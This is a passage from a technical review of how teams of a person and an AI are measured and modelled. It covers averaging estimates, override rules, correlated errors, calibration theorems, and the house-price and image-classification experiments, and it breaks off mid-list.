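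The average of two estimates beats the closer one only if their errors are in opposite directions and, as Herzog and Hertwig (2009) show in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the errors are a and b in opposite directions, with b the larger, the midpoint misses by (b − a)/2, which is smaller than a only when b is smaller than 3a. In scenario 2 the errors were $80,000 and $100,000, so the average missed by only $10,000. If the AI had said $460,000, an error of $240,000, the midpoint would have been $620,000, as far off as the person's estimate. Any lower figure from the AI would have made the average worse than the person's estimate.

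Experiments without AI give some evidence of how often averaging works. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. When they paired each student's first estimate with another student's, the two fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6% of the time. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, had 285 people estimate facts about animals, such as their lifespans, at two separate times. Where a person's two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth, the average was closer than the first estimate in 70.6% of cases. It can't have beaten the closer of the two estimates more often than that. A person and an AI may err in opposite directions more often than two students do, since they work differently, but that needs measuring for each task.

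Averaging never produces a collaborative gain when the forecasts are probabilities of a yes-or-no event. The truth is either 0% or 100%, so two forecasts can't fall on opposite sides of it. If the AI puts the chance of a tumour at 60% and the radiologist puts it at 80%, and there is a tumour, any figure between them is further from the truth than the radiologist's. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves more generally that no rule that keeps the team's probability between the individual ones can beat the closer of them, under a broad class of standard loss measures. Averaging can still beat the AI in this example, but that gain is inherent. To do better than both, the team has to be more confident than either member, which could be justified if each has separate evidence of a tumour.

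A positive collaborative effect on a numerical task is therefore weak evidence that discussion or explanation helped. Researchers can check by scoring the plain average of the same individual estimates. If the average does as well as the person who made the final decision, an organisation could collect the two estimates separately, average them, and save the time people spend considering the AI's advice.

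### Ignoring the AI and copying it

If the person in the example with 25 instances never looks at the AI's answer, the team's answers are the person's, so the team makes 15 errors and the total effect is −2. The team is right on all 8 instances that only the person gets right, which gives an inherent effect of +8, or 100% of the inherent potential. It is wrong on the 10 that only the AI gets right, so the collaborative effect is −10.

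The share of the inherent potential is meaningful as a measure of how well people use AI advice only alongside the losses on instances where the AI was right. The share is how often the team kept the less accurate member's answer where that answer was better. When the less accurate member is the person, they can always keep their answer by refusing all advice.

If the person copies the AI on every instance, the team's loss always equals the baseline, so both parts of the effect are zero. This includes the 8 instances where the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But rejecting a correct AI answer for a wrong one counts as −1 each time.

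The measure therefore treats the two reliance mistakes differently. When the AI is the better member, under-reliance counts as a loss and over-reliance counts as a missed gain. This is reasonable because an organisation that would otherwise run the AI alone loses nothing when the person copies the AI's mistakes. The treatment reverses when the person is the better member, so following the AI when it is wrong counts as a loss, and rejecting its correct answer in favour of one's own wrong answer counts as zero.

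Hemmer and colleagues seem to overlook this difference when they interpret their image classification experiment, in which the AI was the better member. They attribute a more negative collaborative effect to people either relying on incorrect AI decisions or not relying on correct ones. Only the second can have contributed, because a person who adopts a wrong classification from the AI has the same loss as the AI, and the formula gives zero.

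Over-reliance does appear in the gap between the inherent potential and the inherent effect. In the 25-instance example, that gap is 8 − 3 = 5, the number of times the person had the right answer but the team gave a wrong one. Such an error would matter a great deal to a patient whose doctor would have been right without the AI, and identifying this harm requires a comparison with the person alone. Readers can see these five losses only if the potential of 8 is reported alongside the effect of +3.

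### When the members are equally good

The split between the two parts also depends on which member is the baseline, and that choice can be arbitrary. Suppose that, out of ten instances, only the AI is right on 1 to 4, both members are right on 5 and 6, and only the person is right on 7 to 10. If the team always follows the AI, it makes four errors, the same number as each member alone. The total effect is therefore zero whichever member counts as better.

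| Baseline | Instances 1–4 | Instances 5–6 | Instances 7–10 | Inherent effect | Collaborative effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | +4 | 0 | −4 | +4 | −4 | 0 |

The team always follows the AI, so nothing seems to change when the AI is the baseline. When the person is the baseline, the team gains four instances by using the AI's better answers and loses four by abandoning the person's better ones. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give opposite impressions of how much the joint decision changed.

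Hemmer and colleagues' formulas treat the AI as the better member when the two tie exactly. This makes the result definite but doesn't help with near ties. Suppose only the person is right on an eleventh instance, and the team follows the AI as before. The person now has the lower error rate, and the split jumps from 0 and 0 to +4 and −5, although the total changes by only one error, from 0 to −1. If instead only the AI is right on the eleventh instance, the split stays at 0 and 0. A single instance can therefore decide whether a study reports a large inherent gain and a large collaborative loss, or neither.

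Gross gains and losses don't solve this, because they use the same baseline. When the two members' scores are close, researchers could report the split both ways. For right-or-wrong answers, a simpler solution is to publish how many instances fall into each of the eight combinations of AI, person and team being right or wrong. From these counts, readers can calculate every quantity in this measure with either baseline, as well as both kinds of reliance mistake.

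### A baseline that changes from case to case

Ferrario proposes a baseline that avoids having to name a better member. On each instance, he compares the team with whichever individual answer was closer:

Ψ = average of min(l_H, l_AI) − L_I

The average of the smaller losses equals the collaborative potential, so Ψ equals CE − CP_inh. In the 25-instance example, it is 5 − 9 = −4, or 4 − 8. The team gets credit for the three problems that neither member could solve. It loses a point for each of the five instances on which it was wrong although the person was right, and for each of the two on which it was wrong although the AI was right. On the ten instances with tied members, Ψ is −4 whichever member comes first, because the team followed the AI to four wrong answers that the person could have corrected.

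To show why this could matter, Ferrario constructs an example in which the person and the AI each have an average loss of 2 and the team has an average loss of 1. By the usual standard, the team achieves complementarity. But in every case either the person or the AI has a loss of 0, so the team always does worse than the better of their two answers. He argues that the stricter baseline suits work in which errors on single cases matter, such as diagnosis, triage and judicial decisions.

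A team that picks one of the two answers can score at most zero under this baseline, even if it always picks the better one. Ferrario therefore counts perfect picking as excellent selection but not as complementarity.

Ferrario's baseline is useful for finding mistakes, but it is a poor guide to choosing between the AI, the clinician and the team. Nobody can run "whichever answer is closer" as a system, because nobody knows which is closer until the truth comes out. In the 25 cases, the AI makes 13 errors, the clinician 15 and the two together 9, so a hospital should choose the team even though Ψ is −4. Ferrario accepts that both baselines are legitimate, and that the usual one may be enough in lower-stakes or large-scale settings where the realistic alternative is one fixed system and average performance is what matters. The usual baseline seems right for high-stakes decisions too, as long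 as the hospital also looks at where the remaining errors come from.

### Describing how the team combined the answers

Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, classify complementarity by how much the person and the AI each contribute to the decision. They treat the joint answer as a weighted average of the person's and the AI's answers, with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Their across-instance measure is the variance of the person's weight over the task. Their within-instance measure is 1 minus the average squared difference between the two weights, so it is highest when both contribute equally to every instance.

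If a team sends half the cases to the AI and half to the person, the weights are all 0 or 1, so the across-instance measure is 0.25, its maximum, and the within-instance measure is 0. If the team instead gives the person a weight of 0.3 on every case, the across-instance measure is 0 and the within-instance measure is 0.84. The two measures therefore distinguish delegation from averaging, which the inherent and collaborative parts cannot reliably do.

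Rastogi and colleagues calculate the weights for the best possible combination of the two answers, but we can also calculate them for a real team's answers. On four of the five houses, the team's estimate was the midpoint of the two answers, so the person's weight was 0.5 each time. Hemmer and colleagues' formulas give a different result for each of those houses: an inherent gain, a mixture of both kinds of gain, a collaborative gain and a collaborative loss.

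No weight between 0 and 1 can turn estimates of $600,000 and $780,000 into $850,000, so the weights can't represent the team's worst decision. If both members give the same answer, every weight fits equally well. The weights also don't measure whether the combination helped, since a fixed weight of 0.5 gets the highest within-instance score even when the average is less accurate than the AI. Someone comparing two arrangements could use the weights to see how people combined the answers, but would still need the losses to decide which arrangement to keep.

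## Formal models of when combining helps and when it hurts

When a person can override an AI's answer to a yes-or-no question, each override either corrects a wrong answer or changes a right one to a wrong one. The team is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are right.

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of the cases where the two disagree, and the person keeps their own answer in a random 30% of those cases. The overrides correct the AI in 6% of the disagreements (0.3 × 0.2) and replace a right answer with a wrong one in 24% (0.3 × 0.8). Overriding at random less often would reduce this loss but not produce a gain. For a gain, the person would have to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong AI answer as a right one, because right AI answers are four times as common here.

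How often a person overrides an AI is therefore a poor guide to the team's accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The team is always right if the person overrides the AI exactly where it is wrong, but right only a third of the time if the person overrides it only where it is right.

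Campagner and colleagues call the more-than-half condition Human Correction. They prove that if the AI is the better member and the team keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree, this condition is necessary and sufficient for complementary team performance. If the person is the better member, the AI must instead be right more than half the time when the person gives up their own answer for the AI's.

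Their seven clinical studies show how well clinicians chose when to override the AI. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinician right when the two disagreed | Clinician kept own answer | Kept answers that were right | Team minus AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 44% | 87% | 46% | −3.0 |
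| Heart traces | 32% | 68% | 41% | −3.6 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 32% | 70% | 39% | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 43% | 74% | 49% | −0.5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 55% | 73% | 59% | +4.3 |
| Spinal X-rays | 52% | 56% | 83% | +10.4 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 58% | 47% | 79% | +7.3 |

If clinicians had chosen at random which answers to keep, the first and third columns of percentages would match, as they nearly do for the knee scans. On the spinal X-rays, clinicians were right in only about half of the disagreements, but most of the answers they kept were right.

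Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts fit this explanation poorly, because clinicians in those four studies kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of their disagreements with the AI. On the knee scans, they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times and rejected a right AI answer 238 times, so they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer more often.

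With more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. An override can then replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the error rate unchanged. Overrides therefore make the team more accurate than the AI alone if those that correct the AI outnumber those that replace its right answer with a wrong one. If 40 of 100 overrides correct the AI, 30 replace a right answer with a wrong one and 30 replace one wrong answer with another, the team gets 10 more answers right than the AI alone, although 60 of the overrides are wrong. The same count applies if the team picks an option that neither member proposed.

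The more-than-half rule also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If missing a tumour does ten times the harm of a needless follow-up scan, changing the AI's "no tumour" to "tumour" reduces harm overall as long as more than one in eleven such overrides is right.

### Averaging and weighting numerical estimates

For numerical estimates, the answer depends on how accurate each member is and on whether their errors go together. Suppose neither the person nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low. Let s_H and s_A be the standard deviations of their errors, ρ the correlation between those errors, and r = s_H/s_A, with r at least 1 so that the AI is at least as accurate. If the loss is the squared error, each member's average loss is its error variance, and the loss of the midpoint between the two estimates is:

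(s_H² + s_A² + 2ρ s_H s_A) / 4

The midpoint beats the AI if this is below s_A². Dividing both sides by s_A² and multiplying by 4 gives r² + 1 + 2ρr < 4, or:

r² + 2ρr < 3

If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the midpoint beats the AI as long as r is below √3, or about 1.73. At ρ = 0.5, r has to be below about 1.30. If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the midpoint never beats the AI.

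A weighted average can do better than the midpoint. With a weight w on the person's estimate and 1 − w on the AI's, the loss is:

w² s_H² + (1 − w)² s_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρ s_H s_A

At w = 0, which means using the AI alone, the slope of this expression is 2ρ s_H s_A − 2s_A². A small positive weight on the person reduces the loss only if the slope is negative, so the condition is ρ < s_A/s_H. Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight:

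w = (s_A² − ρ s_H s_A) / (s_H² + s_A² − 2ρ s_H s_A)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work on combining forecasts, traces this approach to Bates and Granger in 1969. With the best weights, the combination never has a larger error variance than the better forecast.

The table applies the formulas to a pricing model whose errors have a standard deviation of $20,000 and an estate agent whose errors have a standard deviation of $30,000, so r is 1.5.

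| Error correlation | Midpoint's error | Best weight on the agent | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $18,000 | 31% | $16,600 |
| 0.25 | $20,000 | 25% | $18,400 |
| 0.5 | $21,800 | 14% | $19,600 |
| 0.67 | $22,900 | 0% | $20,000 |
| 0.8 | $23,800 | −24% | $19,500 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the agent's estimate should still get some weight, but the gain is only about $400, and a plain average does worse than the model alone. At 0.8, the best formula gives the agent's estimate a negative weight. The agent's errors are mostly larger versions of the model's, so an agent's estimate above the model's suggests that both are too high. Few people would use an expert's opinion this way, and if the weights have to lie between 0 and 1, the best choice is to use the model alone.

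*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when the human's and the AI's errors are correlated above a critical level, no combination rule in a certain class beats the better of the two alone. The class includes confidence-weighted selection and learned delegation.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Calculating the best weight requires past cases with known outcomes, and a person using a new AI model may have none. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) is about a person who can compare the AI's predictions with their own but doesn't know exactly how closely the AI's predictions match the true outcomes. They ask when some way of using the AI is sure to do better than ignoring it. This guarantees only augmentation, since it compares the joint decision with the person alone.

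If the person knew how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, any useful information that their own estimate lacked would help. Without that knowledge, a guarantee is much harder to get. In their main model, where all errors are normally distributed and the loss is squared error, it exists only if:

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the person's signal that is noise)

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and γ is the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. If δ is positive and the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition always holds. If noise makes up a quarter of the variance in the person's signal, γ has to be less than a quarter of δ. The more accurate the person is, the smaller γ has to be relative to δ.

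Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models from 2025. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 survey experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event makes both forecasts wrong in the same direction.

They also tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors less like people's. Only one prompt, which asked for contrarian reasoning, made the correlation between the AI's errors and people's negative, and it did so on only one of the two datasets. On that dataset, the survey experiments, the correlation changed from 0.22 to −0.34. The AI became less accurate, with its squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the combined error fell very slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The best use of the human forecast alone had an error of 0.0052.

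### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who weights both estimates sensibly, except that the person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence even though the AI used some of the same information. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people make it.

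In the model, the unknown quantity has a normal distribution that the person knows, and the loss is squared error. There are many independent, equally informative cues about the quantity, and the person and the AI each average the cues they have. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so an estimate based on more cues is more precise. τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the person's and the AI's estimates, and τ_0 is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

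The person knows all three precisions and weights each source in proportion to its precision. This would be ideal if no cue were shared. With T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A, the average losses are:

- person alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_A)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The term 2λτ_A/T² is the penalty for overlap. Subtracting the first loss from the third shows that AI help pays only if:

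τ_A > τ_aug, where τ_aug = (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H)

If the person has less than half of the AI's cues, this threshold is below zero and any AI helps, but if they have more than half, a weak AI makes their estimate worse. A new cue improves the estimate, while a cue the person already has is counted twice and gets too much weight. For a weak AI, one repeated cue does about as much harm as one new cue does good, so the harm outweighs the benefit when most of the AI's cues are repeated.

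The AI should decide alone once it is precise enough to beat both the assisted person and the person alone. It beats the assisted person if 2λτ_A(τ_0 + τ_A) > τ_H(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A), which means that τ_A is above:

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ

Complementary team performance requires τ_A to be above τ_aug, so that the team beats the person, and below τ_auto, so that it beats the AI. This is possible only if τ_aug is below τ_auto (Proposition 6). As the overlap λ increases, τ_aug rises and τ_auto falls until they meet at λ = 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)). Beyond that point the assisted person is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone if τ_A is below τ_H, and the AI should decide alone if τ_A is above it.

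If τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has 60% of the AI's cues, the thresholds are 0.4 and about 1.21.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI hurts because the person already has most of its cues. The strong AI has most of the person's cues, so the person's estimate adds little, but the person still gives it full weight. When 60% of the AI's cues are shared, the AI has 12% of the person's cues at a precision of 0.2 and 90% at a precision of 1.5. The combination therefore does worse than the strong AI alone, although the person still does better with the strong AI than without it.

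The last column shows that the mistake causes both losses, because a person who allowed for the overlap would do better than either member alone at all three levels. An interface that separated the AI's new evidence from what the person had already seen might therefore help more than a better AI would.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This conclusion depends on λ staying above zero and roughly constant, which they derive by assuming that a better AI draws more cues at random from a fixed pool. New sensors or new data would change the pool. The model also treats all AI progress as access to more cues, so it covers differences in information but not in ability. Applying the thresholds to a real task requires measuring λ, which Amin and colleagues leave to later work.

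### A machine or a second person

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, use "complementarity" for a different comparison, which is whether a person paired with a machine classifier is more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of machines. A hospital that has one radiologist and wants a second opinion faces this choice between adding another radiologist and adding a machine.

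In their model, each classifier, human or machine, has a hidden score for every possible label. The correct label's score is higher on average, by a_H for people and a_M for machines. Scores vary around their averages with a normal distribution, and two classifiers' scores for the same label have a correlation ρ. A statistical formula that knows these quantities combines the two sets of scores. If human and machine scores have the same standard deviation σ, the accuracy of each pair rises with:

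- two people: (a_H/σ) × √(2/(1 + ρ_HH))
- two machines: (a_M/σ) × √(2/(1 + ρ_MM))
- one of each: (1/σ) × √((a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ_HM a_H a_M)/(1 − ρ_HM²))

The mixed pair is best exactly when its expression has the largest value of the three. When people and machines are equally good, all three expressions have the same form, so the pair with the lowest correlation is best.

To test this, Steyvers and colleagues collected 28,997 classifications of noise-distorted images from 145 people and ran five image-recognition networks on the same images. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Human-machine pairs therefore had an advantage, but only within a "relatively narrow band" of differences in accuracy.

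The formulas show roughly how narrow the band is. At the correlations used to draw it (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for machines), a machine weaker than the person needs a score advantage, a_M, of at least about 79% of the person's, a_H. A person weaker than the machine needs an a_H of at least about 72% of a_M. If human and machine scores were uncorrelated, these minimums would fall to about 48% and 41%. Below them, the weaker partner adds less than a second copy of the stronger one would.

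Confidence ratings made the combination more accurate. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the formula used only the two chosen labels, and 74.8% when it also used both members' confidence and corrected for the labels each tended to confuse.

A mixed pair that fails the previous test can still beat both of its members. A formula with the correct parameters does at least as well on average as the better member, because it can ignore the other one. The participants never saw the machine's answer, so the results apply to a formula that combines separate answers, not to a person who takes advice.

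### Differences between kinds of instance

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) models how a team can gain from the person and the AI being good at different kinds of instance. The person and the AI each have one loss for each kind. The model assumes that the team's loss on a kind depends only on those two losses and always lies between them. It therefore equals w × (person's loss) + (1 − w) × (AI's loss), where the weight w is between 0 and 1 and can differ between kinds.

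It follows that complementary team performance is impossible if both members' losses are the same on every kind, if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind, or if the weight w never changes. For example, w is constant for the person who overrides a random 30% of disagreements.

If the AI is the better member, the exact condition for beating both is:

(L_H − L_AI) × (average w) < Cov(w, AI's loss − person's loss)

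The covariance measures how much the team shifts weight towards the person where the person has the advantage. The left side is the accuracy lost by giving any weight to the less accurate member. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which doctors and an algorithm rate disease severity for two equally common kinds of patient.

| Example | Kind of patient | Doctor's loss | AI's loss | Weight on doctor | Team's loss |
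|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild contrast | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Mild contrast | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Strong contrast | 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Strong contrast | 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

In both examples, the doctor's average loss is 0.75, the AI's is 0.50, and the weights are the same. The team beats the AI alone only if the covariance exceeds 0.125. With the mild contrast, the covariance is 0.10 and the team does worse than the AI, with an average loss of 0.53. With the strong contrast, the covariance is 0.175 and the team does better, with an average loss of 0.45. Sensible weighting is therefore not enough if the members' strengths are too similar.

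The two members can complement each other even when both find the same kind of case harder. In another example, the doctor's losses on the two kinds are 1.48 and 0.02, and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights, the team's average loss is again 0.45.

When a team achieves complementary performance, at least one kind of patient does no better than with the doctor alone. The team's loss on each kind lies between the doctor's and the AI's, so a team that beat the doctor on every kind could not beat the AI on any of them. Donahue and colleagues say in their introduction that at least one kind does worse, which is slightly too strong, because a team that used the doctor's answer unchanged for that kind would leave it equally well off. In the strong-contrast example, the second kind does do worse, with a loss of 0.46 instead of 0.35.

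Donahue and colleagues' result ruling out constant weights is consistent with the earlier result that a plain average can beat the AI, because they average losses while the earlier formulas average estimates. When two estimates bracket the truth, their midpoint can be closer to it than either one, a possibility that Donahue and colleagues' second assumption excludes. Their results apply well to choosing between two yes-or-no answers, and much less well to combining house valuations.

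### Fixed rules for calibrated predictions

Many AI systems give a probability, which can be combined with a person's by a simple rule, such as averaging the two or following the more confident prediction. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in general.

They consider yes-or-no questions in which the loss is the error rate. Each member's probabilities are calibrated, which means that among the cases given a 60% chance, 60% turn out to be positive. Alone, each member answers yes above 50% and no below. A rule takes only the members' probabilities and returns yes or no, always giving the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the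 same member, except possibly where another member is completely certain. (Where the chosen member says exactly 50%, the rule always has to give the same answer.)

A small example, built with the method of their proof, shows how a sensible rule can fail. Consider 32 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Person's probability | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Disease | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% |
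| 27 | Healthy | 0% | 10% |

In this example, a person and an AI, both calibrated, judge 32 patients, three of whom have a disease. The person gives a 60% chance of disease to five patients, including those three, and the AI gives 10% to thirty, also including those three. Each gives the rest 0%. In a second group of 32 patients, the roles are swapped. Over all 64 patients, each member alone makes 5 errors. Following the more confident member and averaging the two probabilities each make 6, because both methods miss every patient with the disease.

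Someone with records of both members' past predictions would notice that the patient always had the disease when one member said 60% and the other said 10%, and would make no errors. Calibration shows how often a member is right at a given probability, but not how often they are right when the two members disagree.

Amin and colleagues give an example in which two low probabilities should combine into a high one. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but if their errors are independent, two flags raise it to 83%. If the AI merely repeated the doctor's evidence, two flags would still mean 6.5%. A rule that uses only the two 6.5% probabilities can't distinguish these situations.

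The theorem does not say that such rules usually fail. Averaging may work well on a particular task, but calibration alone can't guarantee it. Several things also escape the theorem:

- A calibrated member who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always right, so a rule can safely follow them. One member could decide everything while the other corrects only errors they are certain about. A 95% probability isn't enough.
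- Knowing that the members' errors are independent, or having data on both members' predictions and the outcomes, can justify a rule that uses both.
- Under squared error, the average of the members' probabilities is always at least as good as the worst member.
- Peng and colleagues leave questions with more than two options open.

An organisation that buys a ready-made rule for combining human and AI predictions should test it on its own cases, with its own staff's predictions, even if the vendor has shown that the AI is well calibrated.

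### What people actually do

The models give conditions under which combining helps, which can rule out some arrangements before anyone runs a trial. They can't predict which answers a person will override, or how much weight the person will give the AI on a particular case. Steyvers et al. and Peng et al. replace the person's final decision with a formula. Donahue et al. don't specify the weights, and Amin et al. assume that people know exactly how accurate the AI is and make only one mistake.

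Different behaviours can also produce the same overall result. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, losses were concentrated where the AI was stronger than the person. People would produce this pattern if they double-counted shared evidence, if they overrode the AI at random (because a stronger AI is right in more of the disagreements), or if they split the difference with a much more accurate AI. Double-counting could be addressed by showing people which evidence is new, random overriding by restricting overrides, and splitting the difference by replacing the midpoint with a weighted formula. Choosing among these remedies requires observing how people change their answers when they see the AI's.

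## Experiments in which the same person decides before and after seeing the AI's answer

In these experiments, a person answers alone, sees the AI's answer to the same instance, and then gives a final answer, so researchers can observe how the person's answer changes. Researchers then know the loss of the person, the AI and the team on every instance, so they can place each instance in a scenario and split the effect into its inherent and collaborative parts. But Baek and colleagues compared average scores under different arrangements in their stock-ordering game, so they could calculate only the total effect.

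Most research on when people follow AI advice now uses this two-step design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such papers and found the design in 20.

### House prices with and without a photograph

Hemmer and colleagues used the design to test whether a team does better when the person has information that the AI lacks. They trained a model to predict the listing prices of houses from the street, city, floor area, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They drew 15 houses at random from those not used in training. For each house, online participants estimated the price, saw the model's estimate with an uncertainty range, and adjusted that estimate to give a final one. One group also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never received. The analysis covered 101 people.

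| Average per house | Without photograph (53 people) | With photograph (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's error | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI's error | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team's error | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |
| Total effect | $2,985 | $15,071 |

Without the photograph, the team's advantage over the AI was not statistically significant. With the photograph, the team's error was about 9% lower than the AI's, a statistically significant difference.

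The share of the inherent potential that people realised also rose, from 34% to 45%. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that the photograph gave people more chances to improve on the model and helped them use more of those chances. But the share would also rise if people with a photograph stayed closer to their own estimates on every house, including those where the model was more accurate.

The losses suggest that this is at least part of what happened. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the negative collaborative effect to the model being more accurate than the participants. But the photograph cut the model's lead from about $88,000 to $37,000, and the loss did not shrink. Using the person's estimate wherever the model was closer would have added $131,000 to the average error without the photograph and $99,000 with it. The net loss was 9% of the first amount and 13% of the second. People with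 photographs therefore seem to have realised more of both the possible gains and the possible losses. The comparison is rough because the collaborative effect also includes gains.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure that could test this explanation, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first says $800,000, sees $600,000 and settles on $650,000 has moved three-quarters of the way. If people with photographs moved less on all houses, they were relying more on themselves in general, but if they did so only where their own estimate was closer than the AI's, the photograph helped them choose between the two.

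On three of the houses, the team's average error was smaller than that of either the AI or the participants alone. Hemmer and colleagues treat this as evidence that interaction can produce a better answer than either one's own. But averaging the two estimates could have done the same if they fell on opposite sides of the true price.

Hemmer and colleagues deliberately withheld the photographs from the AI, but an organisation that has photographs could provide them. Their result shows how much a person's extra information can add, but not whether to withhold that information from the AI.

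### Two AIs with the same accuracy and different mistakes

In their second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy the same and changed which cases it got wrong. The task was to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs and cars. They trained a baseline AI on the correct labels. They trained a second, "complementary" AI on the same images plus one person's answer to each, so that it would learn to classify the images that people find hard. They picked 15 test images on which each AI made four mistakes.

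The analysis covered 144 people, 76 with the baseline AI and 68 with the complementary AI. The team's error rate was 0.2473 with the baseline AI and 0.1461 with the complementary AI, both significantly lower than the AI's. The inherent effect was 0.0368 with the baseline AI and 0.2196 with the complementary AI, while the collaborative effect was −0.0175 and −0.0990, respectively.

The table shows these rates multiplied by 15, because they are easier to read as numbers of images. The row for images that only the AI got right comes from subtracting the collaborative potential from the person's error rate.

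| Images per person, out of 15 | Baseline AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person right | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Only the AI right | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Both wrong | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Inherent effect | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| Collaborative effect | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Team's errors | 3.7 | 2.2 |

With the complementary AI, people corrected 3.3 of its four mistakes but had a net loss of about 1.5 images on the other images. This AI led to better results overall despite the larger losses, so someone who chose the AI with the smaller loss would pick the baseline AI and get about 1.5 more images wrong per person.

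Some increase in losses was likely, because people had nearly three times as many chances to reject a correct AI answer for a wrong one, but the net loss grew almost sixfold. One possible reason is that people trusted the complementary AI less after seeing it fail on images they found easy. Hemmer and colleagues considered this possibility and concluded from their results that people did not avoid the AI's advice.

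The published averages can't establish whether people rejected correct AI answers more often with the complementary AI. With the baseline AI, the person and the AI both got three images per person wrong on their own, and any of these that the team solved would have offset its losses. With the complementary AI, there were almost no such images. If people with the baseline AI solved about one in ten of these images, the two groups rejected correct AI answers equally often. If they solved none, the group with the complementary AI rejected correct answers about twice as often. Hemmer and colleagues mention that some participants made gains of this kind on three images, but the number of gains can't be worked out from the net effect.

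Training the complementary AI to make different mistakes also made it less accurate. Over the whole test set, it was wrong 33.75% of the time, compared with 26.66% for the baseline AI. The experiment excluded this difference by using 15 images on which the two AIs were equally accurate. Participants working alone got about 30% of those images wrong. If they did equally well on the whole test set, they would be more accurate than the complementary AI. An organisation would need to test both AIs on ordinary cases before deciding that the different mistakes are worth the lower accuracy.

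### How often people rightly switch and rightly keep their answers

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures for right-or-wrong answers:

- Relative AI reliance is how often the final answer is right when the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often the final answer is right when the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

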